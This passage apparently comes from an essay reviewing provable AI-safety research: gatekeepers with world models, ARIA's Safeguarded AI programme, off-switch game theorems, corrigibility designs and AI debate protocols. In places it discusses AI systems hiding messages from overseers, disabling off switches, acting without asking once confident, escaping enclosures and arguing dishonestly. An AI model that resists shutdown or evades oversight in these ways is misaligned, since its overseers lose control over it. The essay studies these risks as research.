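Dalrymple and colleagues allow for an imperfect world model by assuming it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that probability is at least 99.4% over six ten-minute steps, but the bound gives practically no assurance over the 52,560 steps in a year. If ε is one in a million, the bound for a year is about 95%. Certificates should therefore cover short periods, but calculating the bound requires a figure for ε, and past data can't supply one if an attacker is looking for the case the model excludes. For example, someone who took control of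 thousands of electric heaters could deliberately push the drain above 5 MWh.

Harm is hard to specify even in a simple setting. Suppose a power grid is failing and the controller cuts off one district to save the rest. A patient there who depends on an electric ventilator dies. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some normal standard and another action would have led to a better one. Cutting off a different district would have saved the patient, so the controller's action counts as harm. An earlier plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), gives a sample specification that counts only people who would have been unhurt if the AI had done nothing. If the whole grid would otherwise have failed, the patient would have died anyway, so the death does not count. A verifier could prove either property, but people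 have to choose which one.

Finding the proof has become easier since 2024 because AI can now write very long proofs that a small program checks. The boundary around the AI is a separate problem. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, so developers cannot assume a boundary is in place just because they intended one.

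An AI could also affect the world through the approved channel, for example by hiding a message to an accomplice in the last digits of its settings. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys one bit of information. A commenter on Ammann's post points out that the AI could still send signals by varying how long it takes to answer. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover this kind of leak.

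For the last condition, Tegmark and Omohundro compare certificates to the trials a drug company must complete before selling a drug. Hardware makers would have to ensure that powerful chips run only certified programs. A country or company that refused could undo much of the benefit, even if everyone else's proofs were good.

### Which conditions conflict

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a more abstract world model can make proofs easier but predictions less accurate. A grid with 50 lines, each working or broken, has more than a quadrillion possible states. Modellers can avoid listing them by using one worst-case assumption that covers them all. But if they raise the assumed maximum drain on the battery from 5 MWh to 7 MWh to be safe, even a plan that sells nothing ends the hour with 18 MWh, and the gatekeeper rejects every plan. In practice, it is hard to find a model that is simple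 enough for a proof and cautious enough to be true but still lets the AI do something useful.

Mathematicians have proved only a general version of this conflict. No program can decide correctly, for every other program, whether it will ever do harm. If one could, it could also determine whether any harmless program P ever finishes, by checking a program that runs P and then does something harmful. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre on catastrophic risks, discusses a paper that uses computability theory to argue that nobody can ensure the safety of a sufficiently complex AI. This argument doesn't rule out safe designs, because a gatekeeper can reject every program that comes without a proof, including some safe ones. CSER notes that many popular accounts nevertheless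 took the paper to rule out safe designs altogether.

Researchers can only conjecture about whether the programs that pass could be useful enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a real general AI will keep to its goals. Goertzel suspects that any design with such a proof would need an infeasible amount of computing, but doesn't prove this. The proofs that verification is NP-hard don't settle the question either, since they concern only the hardest cases.

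The battery controller sets only one number, but a chatbot's answers may influence anything its users later do, so a complete model of their effects would have to include the users. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest allowing each person a range of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. But if the range includes misuse, almost any useful answer could lead to harm. For example, someone could start a fire with the oven needed for a bread recipe. If the range excludes misuse, the proof doesn't cover the users people worry about most.

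Nobody has proved that this conflict is unavoidable, but the agenda's supporters largely accept it in practice. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, and recommends it for well-understood scientific fields that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics. Ammann hopes to regain breadth by using one general method to produce many narrow applications. Each application could then have its own boundary, although the general AI that helps to build them would also need one.

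**A fuller specification may require a more complex model.** To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a world model detailed enough to predict which advice turns out badly. Each added kind of harm may require more detail, which makes the first conflict worse. No theorem establishes how quickly the detail required must grow. For the battery, adding a rule about overheating might require only one more equation.

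### Objections and replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing program and attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper. Ammann largely agrees with the objection, but answers that the agenda asks for proofs relative to a world model, not about the large network. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro adds that a language model can run any computation if a gatekeeper lets its solution through only with a valid proof. This answers the objection as long as the gatekeeper controls every way the language model can act.

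A more serious complaint is that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing specific threats and asking how each could occur. Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann quotes, compares the agenda with the proof about the software that landed a rover on Mars. That proof covered errors in the code, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself.

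Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit so others can check them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI could threaten humanity only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate enough world models are possible too. But this doesn't show that people could understand those models. A safety proof also has to cover every plan the AI might try, even though the AI needs only one that works.

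Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible, and argued in the same comment that monitoring would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. The argument about monitoring is unfair to the proposal, because the proof relies on an assumption that the monitor checks. In the battery example, the proof shows what follows if the drain stays below 5 MWh, and the monitor checks whether it does.

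The two sides also disagree about DNA synthesis. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that a synthesis machine would only have to refuse any sequence not on a list that a biosafety board had approved. That property is much easier to prove, but the safety of the sequences then depends on the board. It is also narrower than Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 goal that AI produce only biochemical designs "provably safe for humans".

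Ammann defends a more ambitious test. Scientists would model how each of a virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if none of these interactions could help it enter a cell. This would avoid simulating an entire human body, which Dickson thinks is necessary. Ammann admits that the test would rule out some helpful gene therapies and is beyond current abilities. It would not cover a protein that poisons people without infecting them.

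Dickson also accuses the agenda's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann calls this a false choice, since a proof can establish, for example, that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. Ammann's reply fairly describes the 2024 paper, but Tegmark's talk describes harm as impossible according to the laws of physics, so Dickson's accusation has some basis.

Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts with those too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding counterexamples. AI has since become much better at proofs. The evidence of progress on models is weaker, and Tolmach and Klaus discuss AI-written descriptions of software that were inaccurate. A grid or a human cell is harder to describe than software, because there is no code to read.

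Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but a plan Ammann published in 2026 says that adapting such methods to this problem requires further work.

Perhaps Hatfield-Dodds's most telling objection is that supporters cite well-understood, closed settings to show that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to show that it is important. Ammann answers that securing power grids, water supplies and software would limit what a hostile AI could do, even if nobody ever certified a chatbot. That is a good reason to pursue the narrow guarantees, but they would protect only particular targets, and a general AI could still do harm elsewhere.

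Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people would settle for narrow tools, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro accepts that the conversion is easy and sees it as a reason to put gatekeepers throughout the infrastructure. Governments could control powerful AI more easily if it needed enormous data centres, but Omohundro fears that models small enough to run on a phone may be able to cause harm.

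### A bound on the probability of harm

If nobody knows which world model is right, a guardrail can consider many at once. Suppose an AI proposes an action, and three world models remain plausible.

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, about 5.7%, but if C is true the real chance is 50%. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proved a bound on the chance of harm under the true theory that doesn't require knowing which theory is true. The guardrail uses the chance of harm from the theory with the highest product as the bound. Here that theory is C, so the bound is 50% and the guardrail would block the action.

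To see why this works, let P(T) be the probability of theory T given the data, and h(T) the chance of harm if T is true. Let T* be the true theory. Because C has the highest product,

P(T*) × h(T*) ≤ P(C) × h(C).

With enough data the true theory becomes the most probable one, so P(T*) ≥ P(C) and therefore h(T*) ≤ h(C). If further data changed the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, B would have the highest product and the bound would fall to 2%.

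This version requires independent observations from an unchanging source, and it gives no way to tell when there are enough. Another version allows each observation to depend on earlier ones. For any error rate δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value, with probability at least 1 − δ. A guardrail can therefore block any action that looks too dangerous under a theory still above that floor. But if a theory starts at one in a million and δ is 1%, its floor is one in 100 million. The guardrail would have to block actions that look too dangerous even under very unlikely theories, and some of those theories may predict disaster from almost any action.

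Both versions assume the true theory is on the list from the start. If an attacker does something that no listed theory allows, the bound doesn't apply. They also assume somebody has defined harm and that the guardrail calculates the probabilities correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues say exact calculation is usually infeasible, and suggest using neural networks whose estimates improve with more computation. The theorem doesn't automatically apply to such estimates, because a network could miss the one theory that predicts harm.

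The bound applies to one action at a time. If each of 1,000 actions has a 0.1% chance of harm, adding the chances gives an upper bound of 100% on the total risk. An operator who wants a low total risk has to set a much stricter limit for each action.

### How ARIA changed its programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas that the British government has funded. Dalrymple designed it to develop modelling and proof tools, train AI to use them, and demonstrate a gatekeeper in a field such as electricity supply.

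Dalrymple also hoped to change how countries and companies competed over AI. According to the 2024 plan, they might agree to use powerful AI only with quantitative safety guarantees if this method could make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. These figures were only rough targets because they came from a simplified model of the players' choices.

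In November 2025 ARIA halted the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's reasons. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so general models would probably soon have the skills that ARIA had planned to pay a special team to develop. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

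ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that ARIA had hoped to show developers a safer way to offer powerful AI than through a general chat service. It had hypothesized that companies might keep high-risk AI from general release, but progress had disproved this. It also considered secure software a more urgent need. Existing projects on physical systems were to continue to their planned end.

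By May 2026 Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, says that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. Energy grids and supply chains remain on its list of possible applications.

ARIA attributed these changes to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement. It did not report that a gatekeeper had failed or that a proof was impossible, and in 2025 it described its conviction in the programme's vision as "unchanged", so the changes don't refute the agenda. ARIA's reasons do weaken the case that institutions will require certificates in time, which is one of the conditions for the agenda's broadest guarantee. The changes also postpone the evidence that would best answer the critics, since verifying a program provides little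 evidence about whether anyone can model a national grid well enough.

Another uncertainty listed in Ammann's plan is how much AI can help with formal methods. The programme assumes that AI can help without people having to trust it blindly, but its usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A proof checker won't catch a misleading world model that an unreliable AI helped to write, so people have to audit the models and specifications themselves.

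ARIA's current funding call, described on a later version of its programme page, is for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group then attacks each verified system.

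## Applying the checks to theorems about an AI's incentives

A gatekeeper blocks unsafe actions whatever the AI behind it is trying to do. Other researchers have looked for guarantees about the AI's own incentives, such as a proof that it would do better by letting people switch it off than by stopping them. These theorems resemble Vickrey's, in which the rules of a second-price auction make honest bidding serve the bidder's own goal. An AI's designer, however, can try to choose the goal as well as the rules.

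### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. In an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed giving the machine a different goal: to do whatever a particular person wants while remaining uncertain what that is.

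In their game, the machine is considering a single action that is worth U to the person. U may be negative, and the machine has only probabilities for it. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. The payoff is U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the machine off, for a payoff of 0.

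Suppose the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting then yields the larger of U and 0, which is never less than either. Writing E for the average over everything the machine considers possible,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the machine can do without asking. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, asking is strictly better because it avoids the bad cases and keeps the good ones.

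*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with another of Russell's examples. A digital assistant could book Alice an expensive hotel whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it without asking yields 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice agrees with 60% probability, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average, so asking yields 18 on average.

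### When the person can be wrong

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. The person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Acting without asking yields

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

and deferring yields

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

Deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, the probability that the machine's own best guess is wrong. The machine therefore does best to follow whichever is less likely to be wrong, its own guess or the judgment it would defer to.

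| Machine's confidence, p | Payoff from acting | Payoff from deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

A machine that is certain has no reason to defer to a person who sometimes makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result, that when the person is not fully rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

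Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for errors that become rarer as more is at stake. Let π(U) be the chance that the person allows an action worth U. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from deferring is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first part is large if the machine is very uncertain and the person's decisions respond sharply to what is at stake. The second part is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the gain would be negative, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error,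 and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

The incentive to defer also weakens as the machine learns. Suppose p is 0.6 and the person errs 10% of the time. The machine asks, and she approves. A correct approval had a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and a mistaken one 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so p rises to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. If the same choice comes up again, the machine's own guess has a 7% chance of being wrong, while a new answer from her has a 10% chance. After one approval, the machine does better by acting without asking.

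A designer could prevent this by keeping the machine permanently uncertain, but an assistant that never learns what its user wants is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine produces less value if it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. In the example, always asking yields 8.3 and acting yields 8.6. Many people would accept this small loss to keep control, but the machine's goal includes only the value of the action.

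The off switch is also least reliable when people most need it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes researcher Ryan Carey's objection that the result is fragile if the machine starts with mistaken beliefs about the person. Suppose the true p is 0.6, but a programming error makes the machine start at 0.95. It will then ignore a person who errs 10% of the time, and its actions will yield 2 on average, whereas deferring would have yielded 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person is the machine's only source of information in their game. A machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

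### When the machine knows things the person does not

The proof assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is either legacy or modern, with all four combinations equally likely. Only the user knows the operating system version, and only the assistant knows the type of code. The table gives the payoff from running the code.

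| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The user can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so she agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

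The assistant could do better still by telling her which code it has, because she would then agree only in the two good cases, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if an AI can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. If a system doesn't meet this condition, that can be fixed when the AI's information fits into a message. An AI that has read a million documents can't pass on everything, and partial improvements in communication may make it defer less. In a variant of the example with three versions, telling the user the exact version instead of only its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then asks less often. Garber and colleagues also construct cases where allowing the AI one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

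In all these cases the assistant avoids asking because not asking gives the user a higher payoff, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoffs may not include everything the user cares about. For example, she may want the final say over her own files.

### Neth's objections

Neth gives a version of the hotel example in which deference stops being worthwhile at a much lower error rate. The hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that Alice would like it. Booking yields 40 on average. If she answers wrongly with probability e, asking yields 40.5 − 41e, so asking is worse once e exceeds about 1.2%. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, asking would be worse for an equally confident assistant only once e exceeded 10%. The limit is lower here because wrongly refusing a good hotel loses her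 45 on average, while wrongly accepting a bad one loses her only 5. People mishear questions, deceive themselves and sometimes lie about what they want, so an error rate above 1.2% is plausible.

The machine may be right to ignore someone who is often wrong. Neth accepts this for a machine with sensible starting beliefs, but the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying correctly what people want. If the machine defers only when its starting beliefs are suitable, designers have to specify those beliefs correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

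Neth also doubts that every AI would value what it could learn by asking. The usual theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises its average payoff and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is NP-hard, and an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence because it could be misleading. This objection matters less if the person's answer takes effect automatically, because the AI then doesn't have to interpret it.

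The conditions also conflict with the reason for building advanced AI, which is to have systems that make fewer mistakes than people do. In the simple game, such a system has no incentive to defer. Deference therefore cannot be guaranteed in a system built for this purpose if it defers only to get better results. To avoid the conflict, a designer has to give the system some other reason to defer.

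### Designs that make deference a goal

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the machine five objectives in order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

A version with only two objectives shows how this works. Suppose the machine scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. If deference has a weight of 11 and the task a weight of 1, acting without approval loses 22 points on deference and gains at most 20 on the task. The machine therefore always waits, however often the person errs and whatever each side knows. Nayebi presents this as an answer to Garber and colleagues. With this scoring, the assistant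 in their example would always ask about the code, and the user would get 1 instead of 1.75 unless the assistant also told her which code it had.

The proof is easy because the objective directly rewards the behaviour that the theorem guarantees. Showing that a trained machine has this objective is harder. For machines that learn approximate versions of the five objectives, Nayebi proves an upper bound on the chance of failure that grows in proportion to the errors. But the bound depends on the largest error in any possible situation, which developers can't measure from a sample of tests.

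Nayebi's theorem for machines that act many times has conditions that can all hold only if the machine gives future rewards very little weight. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times as much as one now. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest score available in one step. One of those margins is at most α, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while M is more than 4α because three other objectives have larger weights. So α must be greater than 8αγ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. A reward two steps away then counts for at most about 1% as much as an immediate one, but people want agents that can plan much further ahead. The theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure is also proportional to the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term for each step. With γ below 1/9, this sum exceeds 400 million after ten steps, so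 even tiny learning errors would make the limit useless. A better proof might avoid this, since ranked objectives don't obviously require the machine to be short-sighted.

A machine that always defers can still do harm if the person approves a harmful action. Nayebi proves that people benefit overall, but only if the overseer always switches the machine off when she expects the action to do more harm than good. The benefit therefore still depends on human judgement, although the machine's deference no longer does. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies the related problem of when to use human oversight if people can check only some of what an AI does.

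Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses the opposite approach, in which the AI's main goal is to be switched off and its useful task comes second. The AI runs inside a deliberately weak enclosure with an off button just outside. Any AI capable of doing serious harm should be able to get out and press the button. Conitzer shows that nobody would ever build a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold:

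- Some lower level of ability, short of dangerous, is enough to escape the enclosure.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before building anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The last one is about the operator, and a company with competitors might be tempted to strengthen the enclosure and continue.

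### What the debate theorem promises

All these designs rely on a person who can judge what the AI proposes, but the proposal may be too complicated for her. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested having two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner.

Suppose one AI claims that a calculation of about a million steps gives the answer 7, and its opponent disagrees. The first AI states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. The opponent says which half contains an error, and the two AIs repeat this with the disputed half. After 20 rounds a single step remains, which the judge can check herself.

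Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who can do only a moderate amount of work can get the right answer to any question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. An AI arguing without an opponent could convince such a judge only of answers with a proof short enough for her to check.

Optimal play in a debate may require more computing power than any real system will ever have. The judge must be right about the final step, and a low average error rate isn't enough, because a dishonest debater will steer toward claims the judge gets wrong. The formal model avoids this problem by defining the right answer to the smallest questions as whatever the human judge decides, so if people share a mistaken belief, a perfect debate can reproduce it. The debaters must also be real opponents,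 just as bidders in a VCG auction must not collude.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem that had come up in practice as well as in theory. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that both sides know one part is wrong, but neither can find out which.

The standard example uses prime numbers. The number 8,633 is 89 × 97, so it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. The opponent only has to point to the range with 89 in it. But if the number is the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long, no known method can find those primes in a reasonable time. Both debaters can still use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, so they know one of the claims about the ranges is false. The honest debater has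 to guess which range to challenge, and will almost certainly lose.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the opponent has to do. One AI, the prover, still breaks the claim into parts, but the other, the estimator, now gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If there are four ranges and nobody knows which one contains the factor, the estimator can say that each claim has a 25% chance of being false. The prover can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, so it gains very little by arguing dishonestly.

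They prove that the estimator can do this with computing power comparable to the prover's, but "comparable" here allows a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts at each level of the argument. That factor is about 4,000 for four parts and a billion for ten, so in practice each level can have only a few parts.

The protocol also adds a condition called *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing between true and false whenever each part has at most a probability ε of doing so. For example, if a conclusion depends on what most studies found and two thirds of them support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse it, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all 1,000 steps to be right, ρ is 1,000. The guarantee protects people from false answers, but it may deny them some true ones because the estimator will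 reject a correct argument that is too unstable.

The guarantee also requires training to meet strict conditions. When ρ is 4 and arguments have five levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if it has stable arguments, and knows the answer to every part of them, on all but about one question in 400,000. Training must also bring both debaters almost equally close to the best possible play. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that left an error in the proof, which three of the researchers found and fixed.

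### A debate in which honesty is always best

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice, the first debater, claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion. The conclusion is true if most of the papers support it. If it is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims are false. Even if Bob, the second debater, knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one of the 66 claims at random and have at least a 25% chance of finding a false one. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single mistake could reverse the result. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

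In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, as it is for bidders in a Vickrey auction. In the earlier protocol, the estimator's best strategy depended on the prover's. Li and colleagues expect this change to make training more stable. Their guarantee also holds for each question rather than on average.

Catching a lie may take many attempts. If ρ is 4 and the argument has five levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching it, so a 99% chance requires about 4,700 debates. Checking every claim in an argument with 99 parts at each level would require 9.5 billion judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better on the same argument. A guarantee that requires much less human judgement is therefore structurally unreachable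 for such protocols. If an argument has 1,000 indispensable steps, they can't do much better than checking every step. A proof checker can check every step in mathematics and software, but not in a legal case or a medical judgement.

### Experiments with real judges

The theorems do not predict how much a debate between today's models will help a human judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured this using claims about COVID-19. The judges included people with mainstream initial views and people with sceptical ones. Some watched two AIs argue opposite sides, while others heard a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time. Debate improved accuracy by 6.9%, and the single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

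Debate doesn't help every judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The two models were almost equally accurate beforehand, so a developer could not have used their initial accuracy to predict which one debate would help. Neither result is conclusive by itself, since changes at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.

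How much debate helps also depends on the type of question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate has worked well when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see, while earlier experiments in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains over a single adviser. The paper found that debate can help a weaker judge reward a stronger model, but it used questions whose answers researchers can verify and did not test the larger claim that training by debate produces honest systems.

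Debate is more likely to work if it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives some indirect evidence that it is easier. The paper first measured models' beliefs about subjective questions, then found that the models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. But these questions had no correct answers, so the result doesn't show that true positions are easier to argue for. A model that sincerely holds a false belief might have the same advantage.

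### Bidders and trained systems

Many conditions of the incentive theorems have close counterparts in auctions.

| VCG auction | Off-switch game | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders know their own values | The person knows whether the action is good | The judge is right about the last step |
| Values don't depend on rivals' information | The person knows everything relevant that the machine knows | The debate brings out whatever the judge needs |
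| Bidders recognise their best strategy | The machine correctly works out which option is best | Training brings both debaters close to the best play |
| Bidders do not collude | No counterpart, since there is one machine | The debaters do not cooperate |
| Nothing outside the auction depends on the bids | The game ends after one decision | Only winning the debate matters to the debaters |

The comparison fails in one important respect, because a developer has more control over an AI than an auctioneer has over bidders. A developer can choose what to reward, train a model on millions of examples, test copies of it, and discard the ones that behave badly. An auctioneer can't change what bidders want, and the medical students and psychology applicants who misreported their preferences show how hard it is even to explain a truthful procedure to people. Nayebi's design, which makes deference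 more important than everything else, couldn't be applied to bidders, because no seller can give a telephone company new goals. *The Veto Variable* also describes an argument by Christiano that training which rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown may produce a stable habit of deferring. If that is right, an AI could behave as described in the off-switch theorem even when the theorem's conditions fail.

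An economist usually has a good idea of what bidders want, even without knowing how much they will pay. A company that wins a licence keeps the profit, so it has a lasting reason to find its best strategy. A trained model receives rewards during training, and afterwards it follows whatever patterns the training left behind. These may not amount to pursuing the intended goal, or any single goal. Conitzer notes that instructions are only one influence on a language model's output, and that a trained system may appear to pursue the right objective only in the situations its developers evaluate. A theorem about the best strategy for one goal doesn't apply to a system that has a different goal.

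Training also can't do much about the human participant. The off-switch game requires a person who rarely misjudges an action, and debate requires a judge who gets the last step right. Developers can give these people better information and easier questions, but otherwise have little control over how well they judge.
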